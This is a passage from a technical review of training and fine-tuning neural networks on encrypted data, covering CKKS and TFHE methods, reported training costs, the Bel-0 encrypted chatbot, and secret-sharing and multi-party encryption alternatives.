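−λ · ln(Θ − ‖w‖²)

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, Θ is the limit, and λ sets the strength of the barrier. The term's gradient pulls all the weights towards zero, weakly when they are small and strongly near the limit. The client scales every input to between −1 and 1 before encrypting it, so limiting the weights also limits the scores. With 100 inputs per example, no score can exceed ten times ‖w‖. The designer can then fix the interval before training starts. The polynomials and any noise added for privacy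 can make each step slightly overshoot the limit, and the paper derives how much extra room this needs.

When the Adult run was repeated with the barrier and the same polynomial, learning rate and number of steps, every score stayed between −7 and 7 and training converged. The barrier needs a division, which a polynomial of degree 4 approximates well enough. The barrier adds no depth to the step, because the server can compute it (depth 6) in parallel with the ordinary gradient (depth 8).

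These results apply to logistic regression and similar models. The loss of a network with hidden layers is not bowl-shaped, so neither the convergence theorem nor the bound on the weights applies. The paper suggests that a barrier might still help stabilise such networks, but does not prove this. For now, anyone who trains a deeper network under CKKS has to choose the approximation intervals by experience or use functions like z² + z, which don't approximate another function and so need no interval. The outputs of these functions can still grow out of control, since z² + z turns 10 into 110 and 110 into 12,210.

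### Shortening the backward chain

In ordinary backpropagation, the longest chain of multiplications runs forward through every layer, then back to the weights of the first layer. Each extra layer therefore lengthens the chain twice.

ReBoot shortens the backward pass by dividing the network into blocks of one hidden layer each. Each block has its own small classifier, which predicts the label from that layer's output alone, and the classifier's error trains the block. No gradient passes between blocks, so the server can also update them all at the same time. The forward pass still runs through the whole network, and the last block's classifier gives the final prediction.

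The depths below follow from Pirillo and Colombo's formulas for the forward and backward passes.

| Hidden layers | Forward pass | Backward pass, ordinary | Backward pass, ReBoot | Total, ordinary | Total, ReBoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 13 |
| 4 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 23 | 16 |

(The paper also prints a formula for the difference between the two totals. It has a sign error that matters when the number of layers is odd, and gives 3 instead of 5 for three layers.)

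ReBoot's local losses keep the backward pass to at most 5 levels, however many layers the network has. The forward pass still makes the total depth grow, by about 2.5 levels per layer instead of 5. With local losses, an early layer learns whatever helps its own classifier, which may not be what later layers could use best. In tests on small datasets, the networks were about as accurate as ones trained with ordinary backpropagation, though none had more than three hidden layers.

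Another way to avoid the long chain is direct feedback alignment, which *Training Encrypted Neural Networks on Encrypted Data with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Colombo, Falcetta and Roveri, 2024) uses with TFHE. The method sends the error at the output straight to each hidden layer, multiplied by a fixed matrix of random numbers instead of the weights in between. Surprisingly, networks can learn this way. The main reason for the choice was that the system worked with whole numbers of limited size, and an error that passes through many layers can exceed that limit. Depth mattered less, since TFHE bootstraps all the time anyway. Nicoletti and colleagues object that the method is unsuitable for convolutional networks, the standard kind for images.

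### Approximate multiplication in TFHE

TFHE evaluates ReLU exactly, so it needs no intervals, but it has difficulty with fractions. Nicoletti and colleagues built 32-bit fractions that depend on a shortcut called L-mul, which other researchers had tested for running language models but not for training.

A computer stores a fractional number much like scientific notation, but in powers of two. The number 12, for example, is 1.5 × 2³, and the computer stores the exponent 3 and the fraction 0.5. To multiply two numbers, it adds the exponents and multiplies the rest:

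(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

Most of the computation in multiplying two floating-point numbers goes into ab, the product of their fractions. L-mul replaces ab with a constant, 1/16, so only additions remain. For 1.5 × 1.25, it gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.8125 instead of the correct 1.875. The exponent and fraction are next to each other in memory, so the server can add both at once by treating each 32-bit pattern as a whole number.

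The constant is too large for some inputs and too small for others. For example, 1 × 1 comes out as 1.0625. The worst case is around 1.47 × 1.47, where the method gives 2 instead of 2.16, an error of about 7.3 percent. The errors repeat in the same pattern between consecutive powers of two, so the 7.3 percent limit holds for both large and small numbers, except those very close to zero.

The errors are enormous close to zero. The computer stores each exponent with 127 added, so that it is never negative. Adding two stored exponents counts the 127 twice, so the server has to subtract it once. If the sum is below 127, the subtraction goes below zero, and an unsigned integer wraps round to the top of its range. Multiplying 10⁻³⁸ by 0.00005 this way gives about 6 × 10³⁴, and multiplying 0 by 0 gives 4.25.

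Training encounters this problem immediately because weights and gradients are often at or near zero. In a network with 87 parameters, the average weight in the first layer rose to about 10³⁷, and accuracy fell to 33 percent, no better than guessing among its three classes. Nicoletti and colleagues therefore set the product to zero if either factor is zero or if the stored exponents add up to less than 127. The exponent check is needed because nonzero factors can also cause the error, as in the 10⁻³⁸ example. The server can't read the encrypted result of these checks, so it always computes the product and uses that result to select either the product or zero. With this safeguard, the network learned as well as it did with exact multiplication.

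A multiplication error of several percent does surprisingly little harm, probably because each step only needs to move the weights in roughly the right direction. Two kinds of calculation still had to be exact. One was addition, because errors in sums would build up from layer to layer. The other was momentum in deeper networks. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next, so the server multiplies the same running total by the same constant at every step, and the errors compound. ResNet-20, an image network with 20 layers, diverged after several passes through the data until the momentum multiplications were exact. They made up only 0.003 percent of all multiplications. (That experiment ran the same arithmetic on unencrypted numbers, because the encrypted version would have taken far too long.)

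### Training without seeing the data or the loss

An engineer training an ordinary network looks through the data for mistakes, plots the loss, lowers the learning rate if the loss jumps around, and stops when accuracy on held-out examples no longer improves. The server in encrypted training can do none of this because the data, loss and accuracy are all ciphertexts. It can't tell a diverging run from a successful one. Under the security definition that Nicoletti and colleagues use, the server learns only the network's architecture and the number of steps and passes through the data.

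The client can still read the data, so it can do some of the work before encryption, such as filling in missing values, scaling the inputs and compressing large images. But the client is often a hospital that outsourced the training because it lacks the expertise or the computers to do it, and the more preparation the method needs, the less it helps such a client.

For the learning rate and the number of steps, *Revisiting ML Training* offers formulas that don't depend on the data. Both use a bound β on how quickly the gradient can change, which is at most the steepest slope of the polynomial times the number of inputs per example. The learning rate is 1/β, and the number of steps is

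T = 2β · (starting loss) / ρ²

In one test, the model had to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, with a polynomial fitted between −20 and 20. β was about 19.1, which gives a learning rate of 0.052. A logistic regression that starts with all its weights at zero gives every example a probability of one half, so its starting loss is always 0.693. With ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 2,650 steps. An engineer who could watch the loss might well have stopped earlier, and every unnecessary step under encryption takes a lot of computation.

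The formulas cover only models with a single layer. For deeper models, the usual approach is to train several versions with different settings and keep the one that does best on held-out data, but the server can't identify the best version because it can't read the encrypted accuracies. Colombo and colleagues designed a procedure that makes the choice under encryption, so the client receives the best network and the server never learns the accuracies. The server still has to train every candidate.

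The client could decrypt the loss from time to time and tell the server whether to continue, but it would then have to stay available, and each instruction would reveal a little to the server about how training is going. Most of the recent work instead aims to train without interaction. The client sends the data once and receives a finished model, so every setting has to be right from the start. In one run on handwritten digits, the polynomial used to approximate the square root was accurate only between 0 and 10, and training diverged after ten steps.

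### Gradient clipping and differential privacy

That square root comes from differential privacy, which protects the training data once the client publishes the finished model and encryption no longer helps. It ensures that the model depends only slightly on any one person's record. The standard method adds random noise to the gradient at every step. In encrypted training, the client can draw this noise in advance, encrypt it, and send it along with the data.

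Noise can hide one person's contribution only if that contribution has a known maximum size. The server therefore clips each example's gradient, shrinking any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

On ordinary numbers this takes almost no time. On ciphertexts it needs a square root, a comparison and a division, none of which CKKS provides. *Revisiting ML Training* gives the depth of each part of the step for logistic regression:

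| Part of the step | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each example | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid polynomial | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient of each example | 2 | 2 |
| Squared length of the gradient | – | 1 |
| Square root | – | 4 |
| Comparison with C | – | 6 |
| Division | – | 3 |
| Shrinking the gradient | – | 1 |
| Averaging over the examples | 1 | 1 |
| Updating the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 24 |

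Clipping accounts for 15 of the 24 levels, and it can fail without anyone noticing. If the length of a gradient falls outside the interval of one of these polynomials, the clipped gradient can be longer than C. The noise is then too weak to give the published model the privacy its owner claims.

The barrier makes clipping unnecessary because it keeps every score within the interval, where the polynomial's error is known. The barrier also limits the gradient of a single example to a size the designer can calculate beforehand. Without clipping, the step's depth returns to 9. In the paper's encrypted tests, this step ran at least three times faster than the one with clipping, with almost the same accuracy.

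Adding noise only once, to the finished weights, is as fast as the barrier method but lowers accuracy far more. At the same level of privacy, it reached 74 percent accuracy on the handwritten 3s and 8s, compared with 94 percent for the barrier method. The barrier's privacy proof, like the convergence theorem, holds only for convex losses, so networks with hidden layers still need clipping, or some other limit on each example's influence that nobody has yet proved to work under encryption.

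## What has been trained under encryption and what it cost

Researchers have trained neural networks from start to finish on encrypted data, but the best-documented examples have about a hundred weights and learned from 50 images. Researchers working on larger networks have used weaker encryption, run only a few hundred encrypted steps, or simulated the encrypted arithmetic on unencrypted numbers.

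### The record since 2019

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data*, Nandakumar and colleagues (2019) used the BGV scheme to train a network of fewer than 3,000 weights on shrunken images of handwritten digits, reaching 96 percent accuracy. A simpler network and better packing made training more than 50 times faster, but Pirillo and Colombo put the security of that system far below 80 bits.

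Glyph followed in 2020, using BGV or BFV for the matrix products and TFHE for the non-linear functions, with 8-bit numbers and 80-bit security. On a set of skin images, it reached 69 percent accuracy training from scratch and 73 percent starting from a network already trained on unencrypted images. In 2024, Colombo and colleagues trained with TFHE alone at 128-bit security, which limited them to a network of 87 weights. *HE-SecureNet* (Schneider, Wang and Yalame, 2025) mixed schemes again, using CKKS for the matrix products and FHEW, a close relative of TFHE, for the rest.

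The table lists the main results from 2024 onwards. A pass is one trip through all the training examples, and an emulated run does the same arithmetic on unencrypted numbers.

| Work | Network | Data | Scheme and security | Hardware | Time | Encrypted or emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombo and colleagues | 87 weights | 50 digit images, 3 passes | TFHE, 128-bit | GPU | 13,140 min | Encrypted |
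| Nicoletti and colleagues | 87 weights | 50 digit images, 3 passes | TFHE, 128-bit | NVIDIA A40 | 604 min | Encrypted |
| Same | Convolutional, 109 weights | 50 digit images, 3 passes | TFHE, 128-bit | NVIDIA A40 | 1,774 min | Encrypted |
| Same | 118,000 weights | MNIST, 25 passes | TFHE, 128-bit | NVIDIA A40 | 1.07 × 10¹⁰ min | Emulated, time projected |
| Same | ResNet-20, 273,000 weights | CIFAR-10, 50 passes | TFHE, 128-bit | NVIDIA A40 | 1.25 × 10¹³ min | Emulated, time projected |
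| Pirillo and Colombo | One hidden layer of 32 neurons | One training step | CKKS, 128-bit | Two Xeon processors | 190 s | Step encrypted, accuracy from unencrypted runs |
| Same | Hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons | One training step | CKKS, 128-bit | Two Xeon processors | 630 s | Step encrypted, accuracy from unencrypted runs |
| Schneider and colleagues | 118,000 weights | MNIST, 25 passes | CKKS and FHEW, 119-bit | 64-core Threadripper | 115 min | Encrypted, as published |
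| Same system, rerun by Nicoletti and colleagues | 118,000 weights | MNIST, 25 passes | CKKS and FHEW, 119-bit | 24-core Xeon, NVIDIA A40 | 6,744 min | One pass encrypted, the rest extrapolated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Added weights and classifier of a two-layer language model | One batch of 16 texts | CKKS, 128-bit | NVIDIA H200 | 651 s | Encrypted |

### Ten hours for 87 weights

The 87-weight network sorts small images of digits into three classes. Training it took about 90,000 additions and multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in less than a millisecond without encryption. Under TFHE, each operation took 0.4 seconds on average. The trained network classified 92.5 percent of images correctly, compared with 91.6 percent for the same network trained with exact arithmetic. The difference is probably chance, since approximate multiplication has no obvious way of improving a network.

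Colombo's team had needed nine days for the same task. The newer run was about 22 times faster, but Nicoletti and colleagues warn that they used a different graphics card and software library, so the speedup can't be attributed to the approximate multiplication alone. Their second network, with 109 weights, is to their knowledge the first convolutional network trained entirely under TFHE. It took almost 30 hours to train and reached 96 percent.

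For anything larger, the team estimated training time by multiplying the number of operations by the measured time of each. The 118,000-weight network needs 21.3 billion multiplications and 21.2 billion additions for one pass through MNIST. At 0.25 and 0.96 seconds each, one pass would take about 814 years, and the full 25 passes would take about 20,000 years.

For the small networks, the same calculation gives 875 minutes for the run that took 604 and 1,939 minutes for the one that took 1,774, so the projections are probably too high. Correcting the big projection by as much as the 87-weight result suggests would still leave 14,000 years. Additions account for about four-fifths of the total because they have to be exact, so even instantaneous multiplication would save only a fifth.

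The number of weights is a poor guide to training time. LeNet-5, a classic convolutional network, has about half as many weights as the MNIST network, but its projected training time is 48,000 years because a convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions in the image. ResNet-20 would need 24 million years. A network of only 650 weights for a small table of breast cancer data would take about three and a half years for its 100 passes.

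All the accuracies for these larger networks come from emulation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ResNet-20, for example, reached 87.8 percent, compared with 87.9 percent using exact arithmetic. There is good reason to believe these numbers, because TFHE computes exactly and, for both small networks, every weight from the encrypted run was identical to its emulated counterpart. The team also chained 50,000 random operations and found no difference at any point.

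Emulation therefore reliably shows what the network would learn, but it leaves out the practical problems of running it under encryption. At the 263,440 bytes per number given earlier, ResNet-20's weights alone would take 72 gigabytes, before counting the values the backward pass needs.

### Minutes per step with CKKS

Under CKKS, a training step takes about the same time whatever the network's width, as long as each weight matrix fits into one ciphertext. Pirillo and Colombo measured 194 seconds for a network with two hidden neurons and 190 seconds for one with 32. The two-layer network took 630 seconds, mainly because it needed a ring degree twice as large. These times are for ordinary server processors without a graphics card.

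The paper doesn't state how many examples each training step covers, but it is probably one, because the packing fills a whole ciphertext with copies of a single example. At one example per step, a single pass through MNIST would take the two-layer network about 14 months.

ReBoot is very slow, but still far faster than TFHE. Training the 118,000-weight network with TFHE is projected to take five days per image, while ReBoot would take ten and a half minutes per image for a network a little under half that size. Most of this difference comes from packing.

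ReBoot's accuracy figures, such as 96.8 percent on MNIST with three hidden layers, come from unencrypted runs of the same algorithm. Pirillo and Colombo justify this with the 400-step comparison from the previous section, in which the encrypted and unencrypted networks had the same training accuracy throughout. This is weaker evidence than Nicoletti's exact match because CKKS is approximate and, if each step covers one image, 400 steps are less than one percent of a pass through MNIST.

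### The disputed 115 minutes

*HE-SecureNet* reports an unusually short training time. A network of 118,000 weights finished 25 passes through MNIST in 115 minutes, or about 0.6 seconds per batch of 128 images. The paper also reports training a convolutional network twice as fast as Glyph.

Nicoletti and colleagues could not reproduce this. The program crashed after the first pass every time, and when they tried to rebuild it, the tool that turns a model description into C++ produced code that didn't compile. The one pass they completed took about 270 minutes instead of 4.6. At that rate, all 25 passes would take 6,744 minutes, or 4.7 days. For the convolutional network, the gap was 46-fold.

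The team attributes the gap mainly to hardware, since the original machine had 2.7 times as many processor cores and seven times as much cache memory. These differences surely matter, but they seem too small to explain a factor of 58. Compiler settings may also have contributed, but the crashes prevented the team from testing this. Until someone else reproduces the published time, 4.7 days is the safer figure, although it comes from a single pass.

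Even 4.7 days is about 1.6 million times faster than the TFHE projection for a network of the same size. The lower security level, 119 bits instead of 128, can explain only a small part of the difference. If the result holds up, combining schemes is by far the fastest known way to train a small network from scratch under encryption.

### Fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning starts with a network that someone has already trained on public data and adapts it to a narrower task. This suits encryption well, because most of the learning has already happened in the clear. A method called LoRA reduces the work further by freezing the original weights. For each frozen matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product:

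output = X · W + X · A · B

If W is a 768 × 768 matrix, it contains 589,824 numbers, while A with two columns and B with two rows contain 3,072 in total. Only A and B have to be encrypted, because W never depends on the private data. The server can therefore keep W unencrypted and use the faster kind of multiplication for it.

FELID applies this to a two-layer version of BERT, an older Google language model that classifies text but doesn't write it. Zhang and colleagues added LoRA matrices to three weight matrices in each layer, a total of 18,432 numbers. The encrypted classifier on top has another 591,000. The client turns its words into vectors and encrypts them, and the server does everything else. Language models normally use softmax to calculate how much each word influences the others, but FELID replaces it with a bell-shaped curve that needs no division.

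Training on one batch of 16 texts, each with 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), took 650.6 seconds on a single H200 GPU. The forward pass took 372 seconds, the backward pass 258 and the weight update 20. The 919 bootstrappings took more than 60 percent of the total time.

FELID improves on a method by Rho and colleagues that needed 2,300 bootstrappings and 5,238 seconds per batch. Zhang's team measured that time by rebuilding the older method in their own software and running it on the same card as FELID. This makes the comparison between the two methods fair, but it doesn't show how fast the original system was, because that system used the much faster HEaaN library.

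The paper gives the time for one batch, from which it is easy to work out a full run. MRPC, one of its three test tasks, asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and has 3,668 pairs of sentences for training. That makes 230 batches per pass and 1,150 for the five passes that Zhang and colleagues used:

1,150 × 650.6 seconds ≈ 748,000 seconds ≈ 8.7 days

The older method would have taken about 70 days. If the card rents for three dollars an hour, 8.7 days costs about 620 dollars, which a bank or a hospital could easily afford. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers instead of two, so it would take around 52 days if the time grows in proportion to the number of layers.

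Zhang and colleagues conclude that encryption barely affects how well the model learns. Their results support this for the bell-shaped curve, with which the model scored 0.830 on MRPC without encryption and 0.826 with it. With a second curve, the drop was larger on a task that asks how similar two sentences are, where the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.827 to 0.782. The paper labels these as ciphertext results, but its main text reports only the time for a single batch. Six full runs, for three tasks and two curves, would have taken about eight weeks on one card.

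In 2025 researchers at Zama described a different way to split the work between client and server when fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights. The client keeps the LoRA matrices and computes all the non-linear functions on unencrypted numbers. The server only multiplies encrypted vectors by the model's public weights. This avoids bootstrapping and polynomial approximations, and makes it possible to fine-tune a much larger model than FELID's.

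The client has to take part in every layer of every step. One step on 16 tokens took 3,458 seconds on a laptop's graphics card, or about 216 seconds per token. At that rate the MRPC run would take 16 years. A data-centre card would be much faster, but the client would still have to stay online throughout, unlike FELID's client.

### An encrypted chatbot is not encrypted training

On 30 November 2026 Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography group at KU Leuven, released an encrypted chatbot called Bel-0. It runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight NVIDIA B200 cards, starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second, according to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026). De Poorter, who runs the company, says this is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes.

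Bel-0, Belfort Labs' prototype encrypted chatbot, costs more than 600 times as much as an ordinary language model and runs at about a seventieth of the speed, according to a *WIRED* story summarised in Le Fil IA's *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026). Belfort's *Current limitations* lists a speed of 1.7 tokens per second and a prompt limit of 128 tokens.

According to the same page, all users of the preview share one secret key, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it. De Poorter promised in the announcement that only the user holds the key, which is true of the planned product but not of the public preview. Belfort chose the shared key for convenience, because the server needs about 45 gigabytes of additional keys for every secret key. Testers have already used the system with their own keys.

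Bel-0 has about a hundred million times as many weights as the network that took ten hours to train, but the two aren't comparable because Bel-0's weights are public and the server reads them unencrypted. Training on encrypted text would turn all of them into ciphertexts. At roughly 300 bytes per number, assuming full slots, eight billion encrypted weights would take up 2.4 terabytes, more than the eight cards' combined memory of about 1.5 terabytes. Training would also have to store gradients and the intermediate results of all 32 layers.

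The amount of text is an even bigger obstacle. Training can process all the tokens of a text at once, as Bel-0 does with a prompt, so the relevant speed is 128 tokens in about five seconds, not two tokens per second. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. At Bel-0's speed, the forward passes alone would take more than 18,000 years, even if the weights could stay unencrypted.

LoRA fine-tuning is a more realistic use for this technology. It keeps the large matrices public, as Bel-0 does, and needs far less text. The five passes through MRPC total about 2.4 million tokens, and Bel-0 could do the forward passes for those in a little over a day. But Belfort has not shown a backward pass. In FELID, the backward pass and the weight update together took about three-quarters as long as the forward pass, but nobody knows whether that ratio would hold for a model with 32 layers.

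### What "immature" means here

Encrypted training is immature, most obviously in its scale. In the TFHE experiments, no completed run at 128-bit security used more than 50 images. ReBoot's encrypted test used a much larger network but stopped after 400 steps. FELID handles real tasks, but more than 95 percent of what it trains is a classifier on top of a pretrained language model.

The accuracies in these papers are often better than anything the encrypted systems have achieved. A reader who finds 87.8 percent on CIFAR-10 in a paper on encrypted training could easily mistake it for the accuracy of a network trained under encryption. Nicoletti and colleagues clearly label their emulated results, and anyone who quotes those results should do the same.

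There is also no common benchmark. Three of these projects used MNIST, but one shrank the images to 64 pixels, another kept only 50 images from three classes, and the third used the full set. Some papers report the time for a step, others for a batch or a whole run. The software also matters a great deal, as the gap between PhantomFHE and HEaaN showed. Glyph's code isn't available, which is one reason Nicoletti's team didn't compare running times with it. Timing the training of a standard network on a standard dataset, at the same security level and on the same rented machine, would settle many of these questions at little expense.

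Security levels have improved since 2019, and of the systems in the table only *HE-SecureNet* falls short of 128 bits.

A more serious weakness is that Nicoletti and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server. A server that skipped half the steps would still return valid ciphertexts, and the client would get a poor model without knowing why. Belfort acknowledges the same gap in Bel-0, whose server could run a different model from the one the user asked for. The company argues that ordinary cloud services offer no proof of correct computation either. That's true, but it may not reassure customers who need encryption because they don't trust the server.

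### Reasons to expect faster training

*EncryptedLLM* (2025) ran an encrypted forward pass through GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, more than 200 times faster on a graphics card than on a CPU. ReBoot runs on CPUs, so it has probably not had most of this speedup yet.

Better software would also speed up FELID. At the HEaaN speeds given earlier, a batch would take roughly two to three minutes instead of eleven, and the MRPC run would take about two days. This estimate is rough because FELID uses a special kind of bootstrapping that also evaluates the non-linear functions, and HEaaN's version of it might be slower.

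Bel-0 also suggests that FELID is a long way from the limit of current hardware. Per card and per layer, Bel-0 processes prompts about nine times as fast as FELID's forward pass, even though Llama's layers are more than five times as wide. Newer cards explain only part of the difference.

Compilers could let people who aren't cryptographers use the technology. Schneider and colleagues built one that generates an encrypted training program from a model in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. In October 2026 De Poorter's company released a product that runs encrypted versions of models written in PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning toolkit. Nicoletti's failed attempt to rebuild *HE-SecureNet* shows that such tools aren't yet dependable, but making them so requires ordinary software engineering rather than new cryptography.

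Dedicated chips are further off. De Poorter expects a model designed for encrypted computing in 2027, followed by special hardware that should make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029. Belfort also estimates that, well before any new chip arrives, several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar. These are a company's plans for its own products, and they concern prediction. But a chip that speeds up bootstrapping and key switching would also help training, which spends most of its time on the same operations.

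If hardware and software together became a hundred times faster, FELID's MRPC run would take about two hours and ReBoot's pass through MNIST four or five days, but the 118,000-weight network under TFHE would still need 200 years.

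## Other ways to keep training data hidden during use

FHE lets a single untrusted server do all the work, but training is slow and the networks are small. Four other methods avoid much of the encrypted arithmetic. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) splits the data among several computers, and multi-party homomorphic encryption splits the decryption key. Functional encryption lets the server read selected results, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) decrypts the data inside a sealed-off part of a processor. These methods require the data owner to trust someone else or stay online throughout.

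### Secret sharing

Suppose a hospital wants two servers, A and B, to calculate with the number 2 without seeing it, using arithmetic modulo 100. The hospital splits 2 into two numbers, called shares. It draws a random number, 71, for server A and gives server B 31, because 71 + 31 = 102, which equals 2 modulo 100. Either share alone is compatible with every value from 0 to 99, so neither server learns anything about the original number unless they combine their shares. Real systems do the same with a larger modulus, such as 2⁶⁴.

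The servers can add shared numbers without communicating. If the hospital also shares the number 3 as 45 and 58, server A adds its two shares and gets 116, which counts as 16, and server B does the same and gets 89. The two results add up to 105, which counts as 5.

To multiply, the servers need a triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. Neither server knows these numbers, but each has a share of all three.

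| | Value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 71 | 31 |
| y | 3 | 45 | 58 |
| a | 9 | 60 | 49 |
| b | 4 | 22 | 82 |
| c = a · b | 36 | 15 | 21 |

The servers first reveal x − a and y − b to each other. For x − a, server A sends 71 − 60 = 11 and server B sends 31 − 49 = −18, so both learn that x − a is −7. In the same way they learn that y − b is −1. This tells them nothing about x and y, because a and b are random. They then use the identity

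x · y = c + (x − a) · b + (y − b) · a + (x − a)(y − b)

Each server computes the first three terms with its own shares of a, b and c, and server A adds the last term, which is 7. Server A gets 15 − 154 − 60 + 7 = −192, or 8, and server B gets 21 − 574 − 49 = −602, or 98. The total, 106, counts as 6. The servers then throw the triple away, because reusing it would reveal the difference between two secret numbers.

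The triples don't depend on the data, so the servers can prepare them in advance with slower cryptography, or a third party called a dealer can hand them out. The dealer never sees the data, but if it told server A the values of a and b, server A could work out every number the servers had multiplied.

All of this is ordinary integer arithmetic, without noise or bootstrapping. The overhead comes from communication, since the servers must exchange messages for every multiplication and several times in a row for a comparison, which ReLU requires.

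### From SecureML to language models

MPC training of neural networks began in 2017, when Mohassel and Zhang built *SecureML*. Data owners split their data between two servers, which must not collude. Training a network of 266 neurons on 60,000 examples took about 21,000 seconds, all but 653 of them spent preparing the triples.

Later systems added a third server and were far faster. *POSEIDON* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) compared published times for 15 passes through MNIST with a small network. SecureML took 81.7 hours, while the three-server systems SecureNN and Falcon took 1.03 and 0.56 hours. SecureML's time works out to about 19,600 seconds per pass, so its 21,000 seconds probably cover a single pass. The faster systems keep the data secret only if no two of the three servers collude.

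Language models are much harder to train under MPC. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports the time and traffic needed to fine-tune all the weights of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model with about 355 million weights. With 512-token texts, a single step took about 10 minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic. Its method therefore drops backpropagation. The data owner tries many slightly different prompts, the parties run each one forwards through the model under MPC, and the owner keeps the prompts that work best.

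*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) runs backpropagation for such a model entirely under MPC. One party owns the data and the other owns the LoRA matrices, which sit in the top eight layers and contain about 131,000 numbers. The lower 16 layers are public and are not trained, so the data owner runs them on its own machine without protection. The table lists the resources needed for a training run on SST-2, a task in which the model judges whether a film review is positive.

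| Method | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 65.9 hours | 67.4 TB |
| SecP-Tuning | 8.8 hours | 14.2 TB |
| VeilTune | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB |

The first two rows come from runs on the SecP-Tuning team's own hardware, so the comparison is rough. More importantly, VeilTune trained on only 32 sentences, averaging 17 tokens each, and went through them 150 times. On longer reviews of about 100 tokens, the run took 11.8 hours and 20.5 terabytes. Accuracy on SST-2 was 86.4 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for the same training without MPC.

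VeilTune also shows that a shortcut that is harmless in a small network can cause training to fail in a large one. Computers running MPC store fractions as whole numbers with a fixed number of binary places, and multiplying two of them doubles the number of places. In SecureML, each server cuts the surplus places off its own share. This almost always works, but very rarely the result is wrong by about 2³². A training step in VeilTune makes millions of these cuts, so errors occur regularly. The two parties therefore check under MPC whether any gradient is far too large and cancel the step if so, without either party learning that it happened. They cancelled about 10 percent of steps on SST-2 and half of them on the longer reviews. On another task, keeping the faulty steps lowered accuracy from 65.7 percent to 52.7 percent, close to guessing.

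VeilTune depends on a dealer who colludes with neither party, and the reported times exclude the dealer's work. Training might be much slower if the parties had to make their own triples, judging by SecureML's 21,000 seconds. Both parties must also follow the protocol. Security against malicious parties is possible, but according to *SecP-Tuning* it takes far more computation and usually requires extra tools such as zero-knowledge proofs.

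Some systems look much faster because they run less of the network under MPC. *PriFFT* (2025) reports training BERT-base on graphics cards for one pass through all 67,300 SST-2 training sentences in 19 minutes. That is about half a second per batch of 32, whereas VeilTune takes a minute, so the two systems almost certainly don't do the same work on shares. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes a system in which each client trains its own part of the model locally and three servers train only the shared part under MPC, because running complex networks entirely under MPC had been infeasible.

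### A decryption key in several hands

In multi-party homomorphic encryption, each data owner holds part of the secret key. In the toy scheme from earlier, three clinics could split the secret 7 into 2, 4 and 1, with none of them knowing the total. To decrypt the ciphertext (579, 552), each clinic multiplies 579 by its own part of the secret, modulo 1000, which gives 158, 316 and 579. These add up to 53 modulo 1000, and 552 − 53 = 499, which rounds to 5 as before. In a real scheme, each clinic also adds some noise to its result, because otherwise anyone could use the 158 to work out that the clinic's part is 2.

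Each clinic generates its own secret, and together the clinics compute a public key that anyone can encrypt with, as *Privacy-Preserving Federated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) describes. The clinics never assemble the whole secret key, even at the start.

POSEIDON was the first system to train neural networks in this way. All parties hold the same encrypted weights. Each party runs training steps with those weights and its own unencrypted data, which produces encrypted gradients. The parties add up these gradients and update the shared model, which stays encrypted throughout. The data never leaves its owner, and the secrecy holds even if all the other parties collude, as long as they follow the protocol.

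Shared keys also make bootstrapping much easier. When a ciphertext has used up its levels, each party adds a random mask to it, and they decrypt the masked value together. They then encrypt it again with all its levels restored and subtract the masks. This takes one round of messages and replaces the long polynomial calculation a single server would need. Sav and colleagues could therefore use a ring degree of 2¹³ or 2¹⁴ with six levels, where FELID needed 2¹⁶. However, every party has to be online. *Hercules* (2022), a faster successor, also requires all users to cooperate in each joint operation, so one hospital with a broken connection can delay the rest.

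With ten parties, POSEIDON trained a small MNIST network in 1.4 hours, making less than two passes through the data. The network reached 89.9 percent accuracy, compared with 92.1 percent for ordinary training on the pooled data and 87.8 percent when each party trained alone. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 50 parties, Sav and colleagues extrapolated a training time of 185 hours and got 61 percent accuracy in simulation. A party training alone would have reached 28 percent.

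These times are long by MPC standards. POSEIDON with three parties took 73.1 hours to train the MNIST network that Falcon trained in 0.56 hours. The gap isn't always so wide. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) compares the two methods on a medical model that learns from blood cells. Three MPC servers trained it in about 1,200 seconds over a 5-gigabit network and 2,700 seconds over a 1-gigabit one. PriCell, a multi-party homomorphic system, had taken about 1,550 seconds with ten parties at 1 gigabit. MPC sends so much data that which method is faster can depend on the speed of the network.

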